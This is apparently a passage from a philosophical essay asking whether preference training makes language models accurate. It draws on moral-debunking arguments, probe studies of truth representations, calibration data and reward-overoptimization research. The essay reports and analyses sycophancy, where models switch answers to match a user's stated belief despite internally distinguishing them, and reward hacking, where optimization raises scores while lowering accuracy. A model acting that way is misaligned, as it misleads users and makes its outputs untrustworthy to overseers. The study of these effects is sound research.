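In the earlier example, the rater looks up the twentieth president and chooses the Garfield answer. Officials and newspapers recorded that Garfield took office in 1881, and historians used such records to compile the list that the rater reads. This evidence reflects the fact and shapes the rater's approval, so it looks like a third factor.

This is a tracking account, not a third-factor explanation in Enoch's sense. If Hayes had been the twentieth president, the list would have shown him as the twentieth, and the rater would have chosen "Hayes". The same training would then have made the model more likely to answer "Hayes". The fact therefore affects the model's answer causally, through the evidence and the rater. Enoch's realist cannot give an account like this of normative truths, because on that view they have no causal effects and so leave no records.

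The main difference between the moral debate and the debate about models favours the model's defender. Enoch has to assume that survival is good to connect his third factor to the truth. The defender of the Garfield answer needs only historical claims about who wrote down what, not an assumption about value. The debunker can dispute those claims, but the dispute will be about whether raters looked at the list or whether it was accurate.

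Horn describes a case that shows what is lost without such a path. In it, you learn that a supernatural creature with unknown intentions causes all your perceptions, and that physical objects never do. The creature may be giving you accurate perceptions or deceiving you completely. Horn thinks you should stop trusting your perceptions, since their origin gives you no reason to expect either. We are never in this position in actual perception, because trees are part of the explanation of why we see trees. A rater is a little like the creature if all we know is that the rater preferred an answer. If we learn that the rater had a reliable list and used it, we gain a reason to expect the preferred answer to be accurate.

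Some ordinary facts are connected to our evidence for them by a third factor in the strict sense. Astronomers predict that a total solar eclipse will cross the United States on 12 August 2045. A rater who finds this date in an astronomical table will approve an answer that gives it. The eclipse hasn't happened yet, so it hasn't caused anyone's belief or approval. But the motions of the Earth and the Moon explain both the table and the eclipse, so the approval is good evidence of the date.

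Korman and Locke discuss such cases because they are a problem for the simple debunking principle that a belief loses its support if we aren't entitled to think that the fact believed explains the belief. That principle would undermine every belief about the future, including that the sun will rise tomorrow. One repair they describe requires only that whatever explains the belief also explains the fact. The repaired principle protects the eclipse answer. It would also protect Enoch's moral beliefs if we were entitled to think that survival explains moral truths. In the eclipse case, we are entitled to the claim about the Earth and the Moon because astronomers have tested their predictions against many earlier eclipses.

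An appeal to evidence does not justify trusting every answer that an informed rater approves. Suppose a model says it is 3:47 PM in Tokyo, which happens to be right, and a rater with a clock approves. The approval depended on the actual time, but the model had no clock when it answered and will have none the next time somebody asks. Training can make the model more likely to give a fixed answer or to use information in the prompt, but it cannot make the model's parameters track a fact that keeps changing. Raters could reasonably approve the response "I don't have access to a clock", or an answer that repeats a time the user supplied.

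This problem is harder to notice when the facts change slowly. Koon imagines an alien people, the Transarcturians, who feel a strong obligation to keep out of certain regions of their planet but can't say why. Visiting scientists work out that these regions once contained radioactive thorium, which damaged the aliens' reproductive cells, and that selection made them averse to going there. The thorium has since decayed into lead. Koon uses the story to show that learning about a belief's evolutionary origin can undermine it, but it also illustrates how a disposition can outlast its usefulness. Similarly, a model that learned in training who leads a country may keep giving that name after someone else is elected. The raters were right to approve the answer during training, but the connection between approval and truth no longer holds.

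### Whether usefulness is a third factor

People often need accurate answers to get what they want. For example, a user asks which bus goes to the airport, takes the one the model recommends, catches the flight and gives the answer a good rating. A wrong answer would probably have received a lower rating. Usefulness looks like the closest counterpart to survival in Enoch's argument, since preference training rewards it and it seems to correlate with truth.

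But usefulness does not explain why the answer is true. The bus went to the airport before anyone asked. That fact explains why the answer was useful, and its usefulness explains the approval. This is a tracking account again, in which the user's journey tests the answer. Survival could be a third factor only if it helped make something good, whereas being helpful to a user doesn't make a bus go to the airport or make Garfield the twentieth president.

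A false answer can also earn approval because it is useful. A model may tell someone who asks about mixing bleach with vinegar that the mixture explodes. It actually gives off chlorine gas, but a person who believes the false answer will keep the two apart and be just as safe. Approval would then work as Street thinks natural selection worked on moral judgement. The answer succeeds because it connects a situation with a suitable response, whether or not it is true.

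If a defender retreats to the statistical claim that useful answers tend to be correct and people tend to approve useful answers, it still does not follow that people tend to approve correct answers. Suppose that 50 out of 100 answers are useful. Of the useful answers, 35 are correct and people approve 35; of the other 50, 15 are correct and people approve 15. Useful answers are then more likely than the others to be correct, and more likely to be approved. Yet as few as 20 of the 50 approved answers might be correct, compared with 30 of the 50 that people rejected. This could happen if people liked simple answers, and the simple answers were often slightly wrong.

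If approval is instead unrelated to correctness among equally useful answers, about 29 of the 50 approved answers (58%) will be correct, compared with 42% of the others. So the defender must establish the two general tendencies and also rule out a preference for wrong answers within each group. Enoch's fourth step needs similar support. Selection may favour beliefs that promote survival, and things that promote survival may usually be good, but the beliefs that selection favoured could still be among the exceptions.

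For one sort of question, something close to usefulness is a third factor in the strict sense. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts photographs with the oldest first. The user's purpose helps determine which programs are correct, since a program that put the newest first would be wrong for this user and right for another. The purpose also explains which program the user approves. So it plays both of the roles that survival plays for Enoch, helping to make an answer correct and causing people to favour it. I find this the clearest parallel to his argument, and there is nothing mysterious about it.

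Even here, approval and correctness can differ. The program might lose every photograph that has the same date as another, and the user might not notice until much later. The program is correct if it does what the user wanted for all the photographs, which a full test suite could check, but the user approves it based on how it seems to work on the few they look at.

Timing matters for the same reason. Approval can depend on how useful an answer is only if the person giving it has had a chance to find out whether the answer worked. A paid annotator who compares two sets of directions doesn't have to follow either, and will usually reward the one that looks more useful. The customers in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop rated the assistant on immediate satisfaction, before they could discover that a television lacked a promised feature.

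### A general competence

Raters can't look up or try out every answer. Suppose they check a model's multiplication of two-digit numbers and approve the correct products. If the model learns a sound method of multiplying, it will also give correct products for larger numbers that no rater has checked. This candidate is the closest to Parfit's reply, because approval of particular answers leads to an ability that then produces correct answers to questions that played no part in its development.

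Mathematical truth is also the candidate that most obviously lacks a path from fact to rater. No rater has approved the product of 4,837 and 6,291, and numbers don't cause anything. The rules of multiplication determine the correct product. They also determine which answers raters approved for smaller numbers, because the raters knew the rules, and so they explain why the model acquired its method. Like Enoch and Parfit, the model's defender can't appeal to the causal influence of the truths here.

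The defender still has an advantage over them, because we can check whether the ability works. Koon makes a similar point about reading. People began to read too recently for natural selection to have had much effect on the ability, which is probably a by-product of our ability to understand speech. We can still trust it, because we can write a message, ask a friend to read it aloud and hear whether the words are the same. Koon thinks our moral sense is different, because we have no other faculty to check it with. A model's arithmetic is like reading in this respect, since we can check any product with a calculator.

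Koon also concedes that the evolutionary argument may fail if moral beliefs come from an entirely general way of processing information that selection never shaped for morality. This is encouraging for Parfit and for the defender of a model, but both still have to show that the general ability exists, and a model's correct answers to the questions raters checked do not show that.

Suppose that raters check a model's product of 4,837 and 6,291 only by multiplying the last digits, which shows that the answer should end in 7, and by estimating that it should be a little over 30 million. The correct product is 30,429,567, but 30,428,567 and many thousands of other numbers also pass both checks. Training on these raters' approval would equally reward a method of multiplying and a method of producing numbers that look right. A debunker can say that approval favoured the imitation because it was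 easier to learn, while the defender can say that the real method was easier because it works for every sum.

The reward cannot show which of them is right, since both methods earn the same reward. The answer depends on what the model could already do and on how its abilities extend from easy questions to hard ones, and experiments are needed to establish both. If the base policy could already multiply, then the rules of arithmetic explain the model's correct answers without reference to raters, whose approval at most made the model more likely to use that ability.

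## The view that a model's accuracy comes from other training

Like its ability to multiply, a model's ability to answer most other questions correctly may come from pretraining or some other training without raters. On this view, the debunker and the defender of the third-factor reply are both studying the wrong process, because approval only selected among answers the model could already give.

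### How much selection can explain

The mathematics of preference training partly supports this view. Training multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a response with a base probability of zero stays at zero, no matter how much raters would have liked it. Best-of-N selection can return only a response that the base policy produced. If raters chose at random between Garfield and Hayes, the two answers would get equal scores, and the model would keep answering "Garfield" 60% of the time. That answer would still be some evidence about who was president, even though the raters' approval had nothing to do with the facts.

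Kahane held that an off-track process debunks a belief only if no truth-tracking process also helps explain it. Even if approval were entirely off-track, pretraining might track the truth.

Selection by rater approval can still explain much of a model's accuracy. Natural selection also works only on variants that already exist, yet it explains much about the eye. When 80% of raters preferred the Garfield answer, training at β = 1 raised its share from 60% to 86%, so approval accounts for 26 of those 86 percentage points. Approval can contribute more on a harder question, such as one the base policy answers correctly only 5% of the time. With the same raters and β = 2, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16. This raises the share of correct answers to 46%, so most of the model's accuracy on that question comes from approval.

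The debunker can also repeat the argument one stage earlier. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and people write many false things.

### Truth as a means to predicting text

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) answer a version of this argument. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan had written that a bare language model only works out which words are likely to follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. Levinstein and Herrmann accept the description but deny that the conclusion follows. An investor may care only about her returns, but she needs accurate beliefs about companies to get them. Similarly, the ability to tell truth from falsehood might help a system predict the next word, so training that rewards only prediction could produce that ability.

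In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), Herrmann and Levinstein compare this training with evolution, which favoured genetic fitness and still produced creatures that track the truth in some domains. Street likewise accepts that evolution produced creatures that track the truth about fires and cliffs. The comparison supports only a limited claim, because tracking the truth doesn't always increase fitness. Herrmann and Levinstein cite models of strategic interaction in which evolution favours creatures that misperceive what they stand to gain. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

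Knowing the truth most obviously helps a model predict text when writers get things right. For example, knowing who the twentieth president was helps it complete a sentence about him, because most people who write such sentences have checked. Knowing that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon helps less, because people often write that it is.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that even training on false text might reward some sensitivity to truth. They hypothesize that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. If a text says that the Moon landing was a hoax, a model that detects the falsehood can assign a higher probability to a later claim that the Earth is flat.

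To work out how much this could help, they describe an artificial world in which every text makes two statements, such as one about Churchill's nationality and one about the capital of France. With probability ρ both statements are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first statement and so tell whether to expect a correct second one. When there are many possible wrong answers, this check reduces the average prediction loss per text by

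H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is a whole bit if half the texts are false, and about 0.08 bits if 1% are. Even the small saving was enough in their experiments. With 1% false texts, a small network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training data, and after about 7,500 batches its internal states began to separate true statements from false ones. Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta, behaved as the hypothesis predicts: it gave the correct end of a sentence a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones.

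The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But an article can truthfully report that something did not happen, so this does not measure falsehood. Ravfogel and colleagues also use "truth" to mean the answer that occurs most often in the training data. If most writers made the same mistake about Garfield, a model could treat the mistake as the truth. Pretraining is therefore a tracking process only for subjects on which writers, taken together, respond to the facts.

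### Looking for truth inside the model

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can feed in statements that they know to be true or false, record the activations, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups. A linear probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · h)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The weights define a "truth direction". A probe that succeeds on new subjects is evidence that the activations carry information about truth.

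Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model that had no preference training. Probes trained on other subjects classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned to detect a property that correlated with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann list many such properties, including being both true and commonly believed, or appearing in textbooks.

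Later work has ruled out the simplest of these explanations for some probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes published by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with a classifier that sees only the wording of a statement. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the wording classifier scored 0.50, no better than chance, on negated statements about Spanish translations. The probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 for two sizes of Llama-2. But probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored only 0.07 and 0.55 on statements that one is smaller.

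Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes on some early layers were nearly perfect on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" but wrong on almost all of their negations. Probes trained the same way on middle layers worked for both. The choice of layer can't fully explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negations, since those probes were on late layers. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions were reliable mainly for recalled facts, and failed when checking a statement required intermediate results, as when the model must count how many of five cities are in Germany. A study of medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), likewise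 found that probes failed on negation and on questions from a different collection, but mostly still worked when the language changed from formal to informal.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with one of five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the other four.

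These results make it credible that models pick up information about truth without being rewarded for it, at least for facts that many texts state. They are less clear about when this happens, because the main models in the studies by Poulis and by Ying had already gone through post-training, which is everything developers do after pretraining, including preference training. Experiments on base models are better evidence for the view that accuracy comes from other training.

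### Rewards that need no rater

Some post-training does reward correctness. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can compare the model's final number with the right one. For a programming task, it can run the model's code on unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected output. For a formal proof, a proof checker accepts the proof only if the rules of logic allow every step. A response typically earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes passing responses more likely, just as preference training makes approved ones more likely.

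Verifiable rewards don't require a third factor. A third-factor reply has to explain why raters' approval correlates with correctness, but an answer earns a verifiable reward by passing a test of correctness. For example, a program that multiplied 4,837 by 6,291 would reject 30,428,567, the wrong product that passed the raters' rough checks. The program is reliable because its programmers knew arithmetic and tested their work.

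A checker can still be incomplete. A program that sorts photographs by date but loses any that share a date will pass every unit test in which the dates all differ. Proof checkers have a different weakness. They establish that a proof of a formal statement is valid, but the statement may be a wrong translation of the original question.

More training can't remove faults that the tests don't detect. Suppose that 60% of the programs a base policy writes are correct, 10% lose photographs but pass the tests, and 30% fail. Training multiplies the probability of the first two groups by the same factor, so even unlimited optimization pressure can't raise the share of correct programs above 60 out of 70, or 86%. On a harder task, where 5% of the programs are correct and 20% pass despite a fault, the limit is 20%. Here the debunker's Divergence premise applies again, with passing the tests in place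 of approval.

### What post-training does to calibration

Even if earlier training made a model accurate, later approval training could make it less so. Raters who preferred Hayes reduced the share of Garfield answers from 60% to 27%. A base policy that strongly favours the correct answer is harder to shift in this way, but enough pressure from raters could still shift it.

Most of the evidence of damage concerns calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining should produce this match without anyone aiming for it. If a model were 70% confident on questions it got right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering its confidence on those questions. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell in advance how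 likely it is to give each answer. Reward training doesn't penalise misplaced confidence in this way, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards.

They tested this by sampling 50 responses to each question and measuring the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. OpenAI had reported the same pattern for GPT-4 in 2023. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made its calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that result and notes that calibration can get worse even while accuracy improves.

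Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both changes in six pairs of open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They grouped answers by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share that was correct, and averaged the gaps to get a calibration error. With the same prompt for both versions, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and calibration error by 13.1. Three of the models show how much the effect varied:

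| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 78.6% | 5.7 points | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 82.1% | 4.0 points | 11.3 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 57.0% | 6.2 points | 38.4 points |

The formula for preference training shows how it can improve accuracy while damaging calibration. Suppose each of 100 questions has two possible answers, and the base policy gives one of them a probability of 70%. That answer is correct for 70 of the questions, so the policy is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that on every question, 80% of raters prefer the answer the base policy favors, whether or not it is correct. Training at β = 1 raises that answer's probability to 90%. It is still correct for only 70 questions, so the model is overconfident by 20 points. But an answer sampled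 from the model is now correct 66% of the time, up from 58%, because the model gives the more probable answer more often.

Training for approval is not the only cause of overconfidence. The best evidence that it is one cause comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than one that had also learned from preferences. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence after tuning on example responses alone. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that training on verifiable rewards, which don't depend on anyone's approval, also makes models more overconfident on mathematics problems. Overconfidence therefore doesn't show that a model learned to please raters at the expense of truth.

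The calibration results support a debunking argument about confidence. If a post-trained model is 95% confident, a reader shouldn't conclude that it is 95% likely to be right. But the results don't support the same argument about the model's answers, which became slightly more accurate on these tests.

### What a model represents and what it says

Some of the lost calibration may lie in how models report confidence rather than in what information they contain. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave post-trained models the same question and answer, presented the answer as either the model's own or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. When the answer appeared as the model's own, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how the researchers asked, and calibration was worse.

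Probes raise the opposite difficulty, because information can be present in a model without affecting what it says. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are very accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them and still buys the wrong shares. A probe could extract accurate judgements from a model in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore hold that a belief-like internal representation should not only be accurate but also be coherent, work across different subjects, and help produce the model's output.

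Tests of that last requirement have had mixed results. In these tests, researchers add a truth direction to a model's activations and see whether its answers change. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report that this reliably changes what large models do. When Ravfogel and colleagues tried it on Llama-3-8B, correct answers tended to become more probable, even after misleading sentences. Ying and colleagues got smaller effects with a similar model. Adding a direction specific to one kind of truth slightly favoured correct answers, but adding the direction common to all kinds slightly favoured incorrect ones. The most general representation of truth may therefore help someone inspect a model but do little to make its answers true.

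Ying and colleagues also looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match a user's stated belief. Probes trained on other kinds of truth could hardly detect these changes in post-trained models. They did somewhat better in the base versions of two Llama models, scoring 0.74, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 after post-training. But probes trained on such cases detected them well, so the model gave the changed answers even though its activations distinguished them from the answers it had kept.

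Pretraining can explain why a model is able to give a correct answer. But if raters preferred a different answer, the model may have learned to give that one instead, and a person who asks the question sees only the answer the model gives.

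## How often approval must favour the correct answer, and easy factual questions

Preference training can make a model more accurate even if raters don't always prefer the correct answer. A case with only two possible answers is enough to work out how often they must prefer it. The requirement is fairly modest, and easy factual questions should be the first to meet it, because raters can look up the answers.

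### A model with two answers

Suppose that a question has one correct and one incorrect answer, that each has a single reward, and that raters who compare the two prefer the correct one with probability q. The reward model that best fits their choices under the Bradley-Terry formula then gives the correct answer a lead of

r(correct) − r(incorrect) = ln(q / (1 − q))

Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e raised to the power of β times this lead, which simplifies to

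odds after training = odds before training × (q / (1 − q))^β

When q is one half, the multiplier is 1 and training changes nothing. Training makes the correct answer more probable when q is above one half and less probable when q is below it. For a question of this kind, "often enough" therefore means more than half the time, for any base policy that gives both answers some probability.

In the earlier example, where 80% of raters preferred "Garfield", the share of that answer rose from 60% to 86% at β = 1. At β = 5 it would be 99.9%. If only 45% of raters prefer "Garfield", its share falls from 60% to 55% at β = 1 and to 35% at β = 5. Strong training therefore turns the raters' slight preference for the wrong answer into a large loss of accuracy.

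The formula also gives the q needed for a particular result. Going from 60% to 95% correct requires 93% of raters to prefer the correct answer if β is 1, but only 62% if β is 5.

This helps the third-factor reply, because its defender only has to show that something makes raters' approval favour correct answers, not that raters are reliable judges. However, approval has to favour the correct answer on each question separately, because the multiplier depends on the value of q for that question.

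### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 questions, each of which the base policy answers correctly 60% of the time. On 90 of them, raters prefer the correct answer 80% of the time. On the other ten, perhaps because they concern popular misconceptions, raters prefer it only 45% of the time. Over the whole set, the raters are right in 76.5% of comparisons. At β = 5, the model's overall accuracy rises to about 93%, but its accuracy on those ten questions falls to 35%. A developer who saw only the overall figure would miss the decline.

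Other sets of questions on which raters do about equally well can lead to quite different results:

| Questions in the set | Raters right on average | Model accuracy at β = 1 | Model accuracy at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with q = 76.5% | 76.5% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 90 with q = 80%, 10 with q = 45% | 76.5% | 83% | 93% |
| 60 with q = 99%, 40 with q = 45% | 77.4% | 82% | 74% |

The three sets are almost indistinguishable under weak pressure, but under strong pressure accuracy depends mainly on how many questions have a q above one half, and much less on how far above. So we can predict little about the effects of training on raters' approval from a report that they are right 77% of the time.

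How much a user should trust the model's answer depends on what they know about the question. A user who can't tell which kind of question they have asked can reasonably rely on the overall figure of 93%, but one who recognises a popular misconception should use the 35% figure instead. A debunker who can identify the ten questions has a good argument against the model's answers to them, but no argument against its other 90 answers.

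Most questions also have more than one wrong answer, and raters find some of them more attractive than others. Shapira and colleagues show that whether accuracy rises or falls then depends on whether the average of e^(βr) is higher among the correct responses or the incorrect ones. This is a special case of the covariance theorem they apply to sycophancy. The average is very sensitive to the highest rewards. Suppose every correct response to a question has a reward of 1, while 99% of the incorrect responses have a reward of 0 and the remaining 1% have a reward of 3. Raters would prefer a correct response to a randomly chosen incorrect one about 72% of the time. If the model starts at 60% accuracy, it rises to 77% at β = 1 but falls to 27% at β = 3 and to less than 1% at β = 5, because nearly all the probability has moved to the few incorrect responses that raters like best.

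The defender therefore has to show that, under strong pressure, the correct answer wins more approval than the most attractive wrong answer the base policy might give, not just that correct answers usually win more approval than incorrect ones. I suspect this is where easy questions have their greatest advantage, since it is hard to make "Hayes" attractive to someone looking at a list of presidents.

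### Reward overoptimization

In the set that combines the 90 questions with the ten, overall accuracy peaks at almost 94% when β is about 3.7, then falls to 92% at β = 10 and approaches 90% as β grows without limit. The average reward rises throughout. Researchers call this pattern reward overoptimization. Past some point, further optimization still raises the score but lowers the quality that the score is meant to measure.

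Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the best-known experiments on reward model overoptimization in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, then optimized against other reward models trained on its choices. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the distance from the base policy, measured by KL divergence, and then declined. Later researchers found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds that developers can slow overoptimization by repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback, but that they gain less from each round.

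A faulty reward doesn't have to produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward that is too high by the same amount for every response. The scores are all wrong, but they rank the responses correctly, so selecting the highest-scoring one does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimization makes more common. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who describe several possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

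Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each small model achieved. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. Growth is slow in either case, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square root of the logarithm by only about 1.4. Their theory also implies that developers should let the policy's distance from the base policy grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since moving further risks overoptimization.

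These experiments measure how far a learned reward departs from the preferences it is supposed to predict. They don't measure correctness, because the gold reward is itself a language model's preference. In the two-answer model, training makes the answers to ten of the questions worse even though the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. Collecting another million comparisons would only confirm more precisely that 45% of raters prefer the correct answer.

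### How well people check easy facts

Checking an easy fact takes little effort because other people have already done the research. To check who the twentieth president was, a rater only has to find the twentieth line of a list of presidents. The answer is a single name, so there is nothing else to verify, and a second rater who doubts the first can consult the same list.

Raters may still not bother. Let c be the share of raters who check and therefore choose the correct answer, and let s be the probability that one of the others chooses it anyway. Then

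q = c + (1 − c) · s

If neither answer looks better, s is one half, and q exceeds one half if any raters check. If the wrong answer looks better and only 20% of the raters who don't check choose the correct one, more than 37.5% of all raters must check for q to exceed one half. Raters who already know who was president raise s without looking anything up.

Some evidence suggests that people make many mistakes even when checking is their whole task. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reviewed tables of emissions data that an AI system had already filled in. Their accuracy was 68% when the researchers required corrections and 66% otherwise. People with a more negative attitude to AI were more accurate overall because they left fewer of the system's errors uncorrected, although they also changed more correct entries. Reviewing a table is more tedious than looking up one name, so these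 figures probably understate how well people would do on the presidents. But they do show that we can't assume raters checked an answer just because they could have.

People do much better when they already have the correct answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two of the authors graded factual replies against an answer key and agreed on 92.5% of the 120 replies compared. Their disagreements show that grading still takes some judgment, for instance when a reply names more than one candidate.

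Ordinary raters have no answer key, and they disagree more about facts than about most other things. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Their agreement was 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer but only 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, because raters have to look up facts but can easily see a refusal.

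Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same outputs, and factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals did. This is a separate problem from failing to notice errors, because a rater who knows that a guide contains a mistake may still prefer it to a correct guide that is harder to follow. A mistake about who was president is harder to forgive, since the name is all the user asked for.

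None of these figures is q itself. Researchers usually check whether short answers are correct by asking people directly. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), for example, four raters judged whether each of 450 answers to trivia and similar questions was correct. In preference training, raters instead choose the better of two answers, and they may not consider correctness even when they could judge it accurately if asked.

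### How well reward models recognise correct facts

The accuracy of reward models matters more directly, because training uses their scores and not the raters' choices. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 models that score or judge answers. The factual part has 475 prompts, mostly questions that people had actually asked chatbots. Each prompt comes with one accurate response and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model succeeds if it gives the accurate response the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The 21 models with the best overall results succeeded on 67% to 87% of the factual prompts.

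The leading model overall, an eight-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, passed on 84.6% of the prompts. Passing required scoring the accurate response above all three wrong ones, so the model ranked the accurate response higher in somewhere between 85% and 95% of the separate comparisons, far above half. But on about 15% of the prompts, at least one wrong response scored at least as high as the accurate one, and these are the prompts on which strong optimization could make a language model less accurate.

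Two features of the test make the figures hard to apply to easy questions. Malik and colleagues produced some of the inaccurate responses by telling a model to insert subtle factual errors, which are presumably harder to detect than the wrong president's name. They also relied on two language models to judge the responses' accuracy, so some apparent failures may be labelling errors, although they kept only responses on which both models agreed and spot-checked the results.

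Another part of the test uses very easy questions, such as asking for a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score all seven correct answers above every incorrect one, and its scores should differ less among the correct answers than between correct and incorrect ones. The same 21 models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on a measure that combines these requirements. Even on these questions, the reward depends on something besides correctness. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would make a language model's answers less varied but no less accurate, whereas an equally arbitrary preference for a wrong answer could make them less accurate.

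### Length, layout and confident wording

In the two-answer model, if 80% of raters prefer the correct answer when both answers have the same style, the correct answer leads by 1.39 points. A stylistic advantage of 1.59 points for the wrong answer would reverse this lead and reduce q to 45%. For the style to be worth that much, raters would have to choose it 83% of the time between two equally correct answers.

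Raters' preference for lists seems to be weaker than that. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one of the two responses had a list or similar structure, people chose the structured one 65.5% of the time. If layout alone accounted for this, its effect would be 0.64 points, enough to lower q from 80% to 68% but not below 50%. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%, an effect of less than 0.2 points.

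Reward models can exaggerate what raters like. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to increase one feature at a time, trying to keep the other content the same, then compared reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. Most people also preferred it, so the disagreement was small. But for jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. If the raters would have preferred the clear version, their approval doesn't explain why a language model learns to write vaguely.

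A vague answer, like a paltering one, can earn approval without being false. "A nineteenth-century Republican" is a true answer to the question about the twentieth president, but it is also true of Hayes.

It is harder to say when a preference for length is a mistake. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators tended to prefer the responses that the researchers had designed to be better, and about 66% of this tendency was associated with length. But the better responses were also longer, and the researchers caution that the association need not be a bias. The longer of two explanations may contain more of what the user needs.

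*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) separates length from correctness using school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct solution, an incorrect solution of about the same length, and a correct solution more than twice as long. An unbiased reward model should prefer each correct solution to the incorrect one equally often. An older model preferred the concise correct solution no more often than chance but usually preferred the long correct one, so it was evidently rewarding length. Several newer models, which their developers had trained not to favour long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred the concise incorrect solution to the long correct one.

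Automatic fact-checking doesn't remove the problem either. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward for long biographies. The reward increases with the number of claims the evidence supports, even if they are irrelevant. A model can raise its score by adding that Garfield was born in Ohio, which is true but not what someone who wanted a name asked for.

Confident wording is the most important of these features for factual questions, because people use it to judge whether an answer is true. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers to questions about general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. When only the correct answer had this preface, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to prefer the one without the preface,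 although an honest speaker who is wrong should at least sound unsure.

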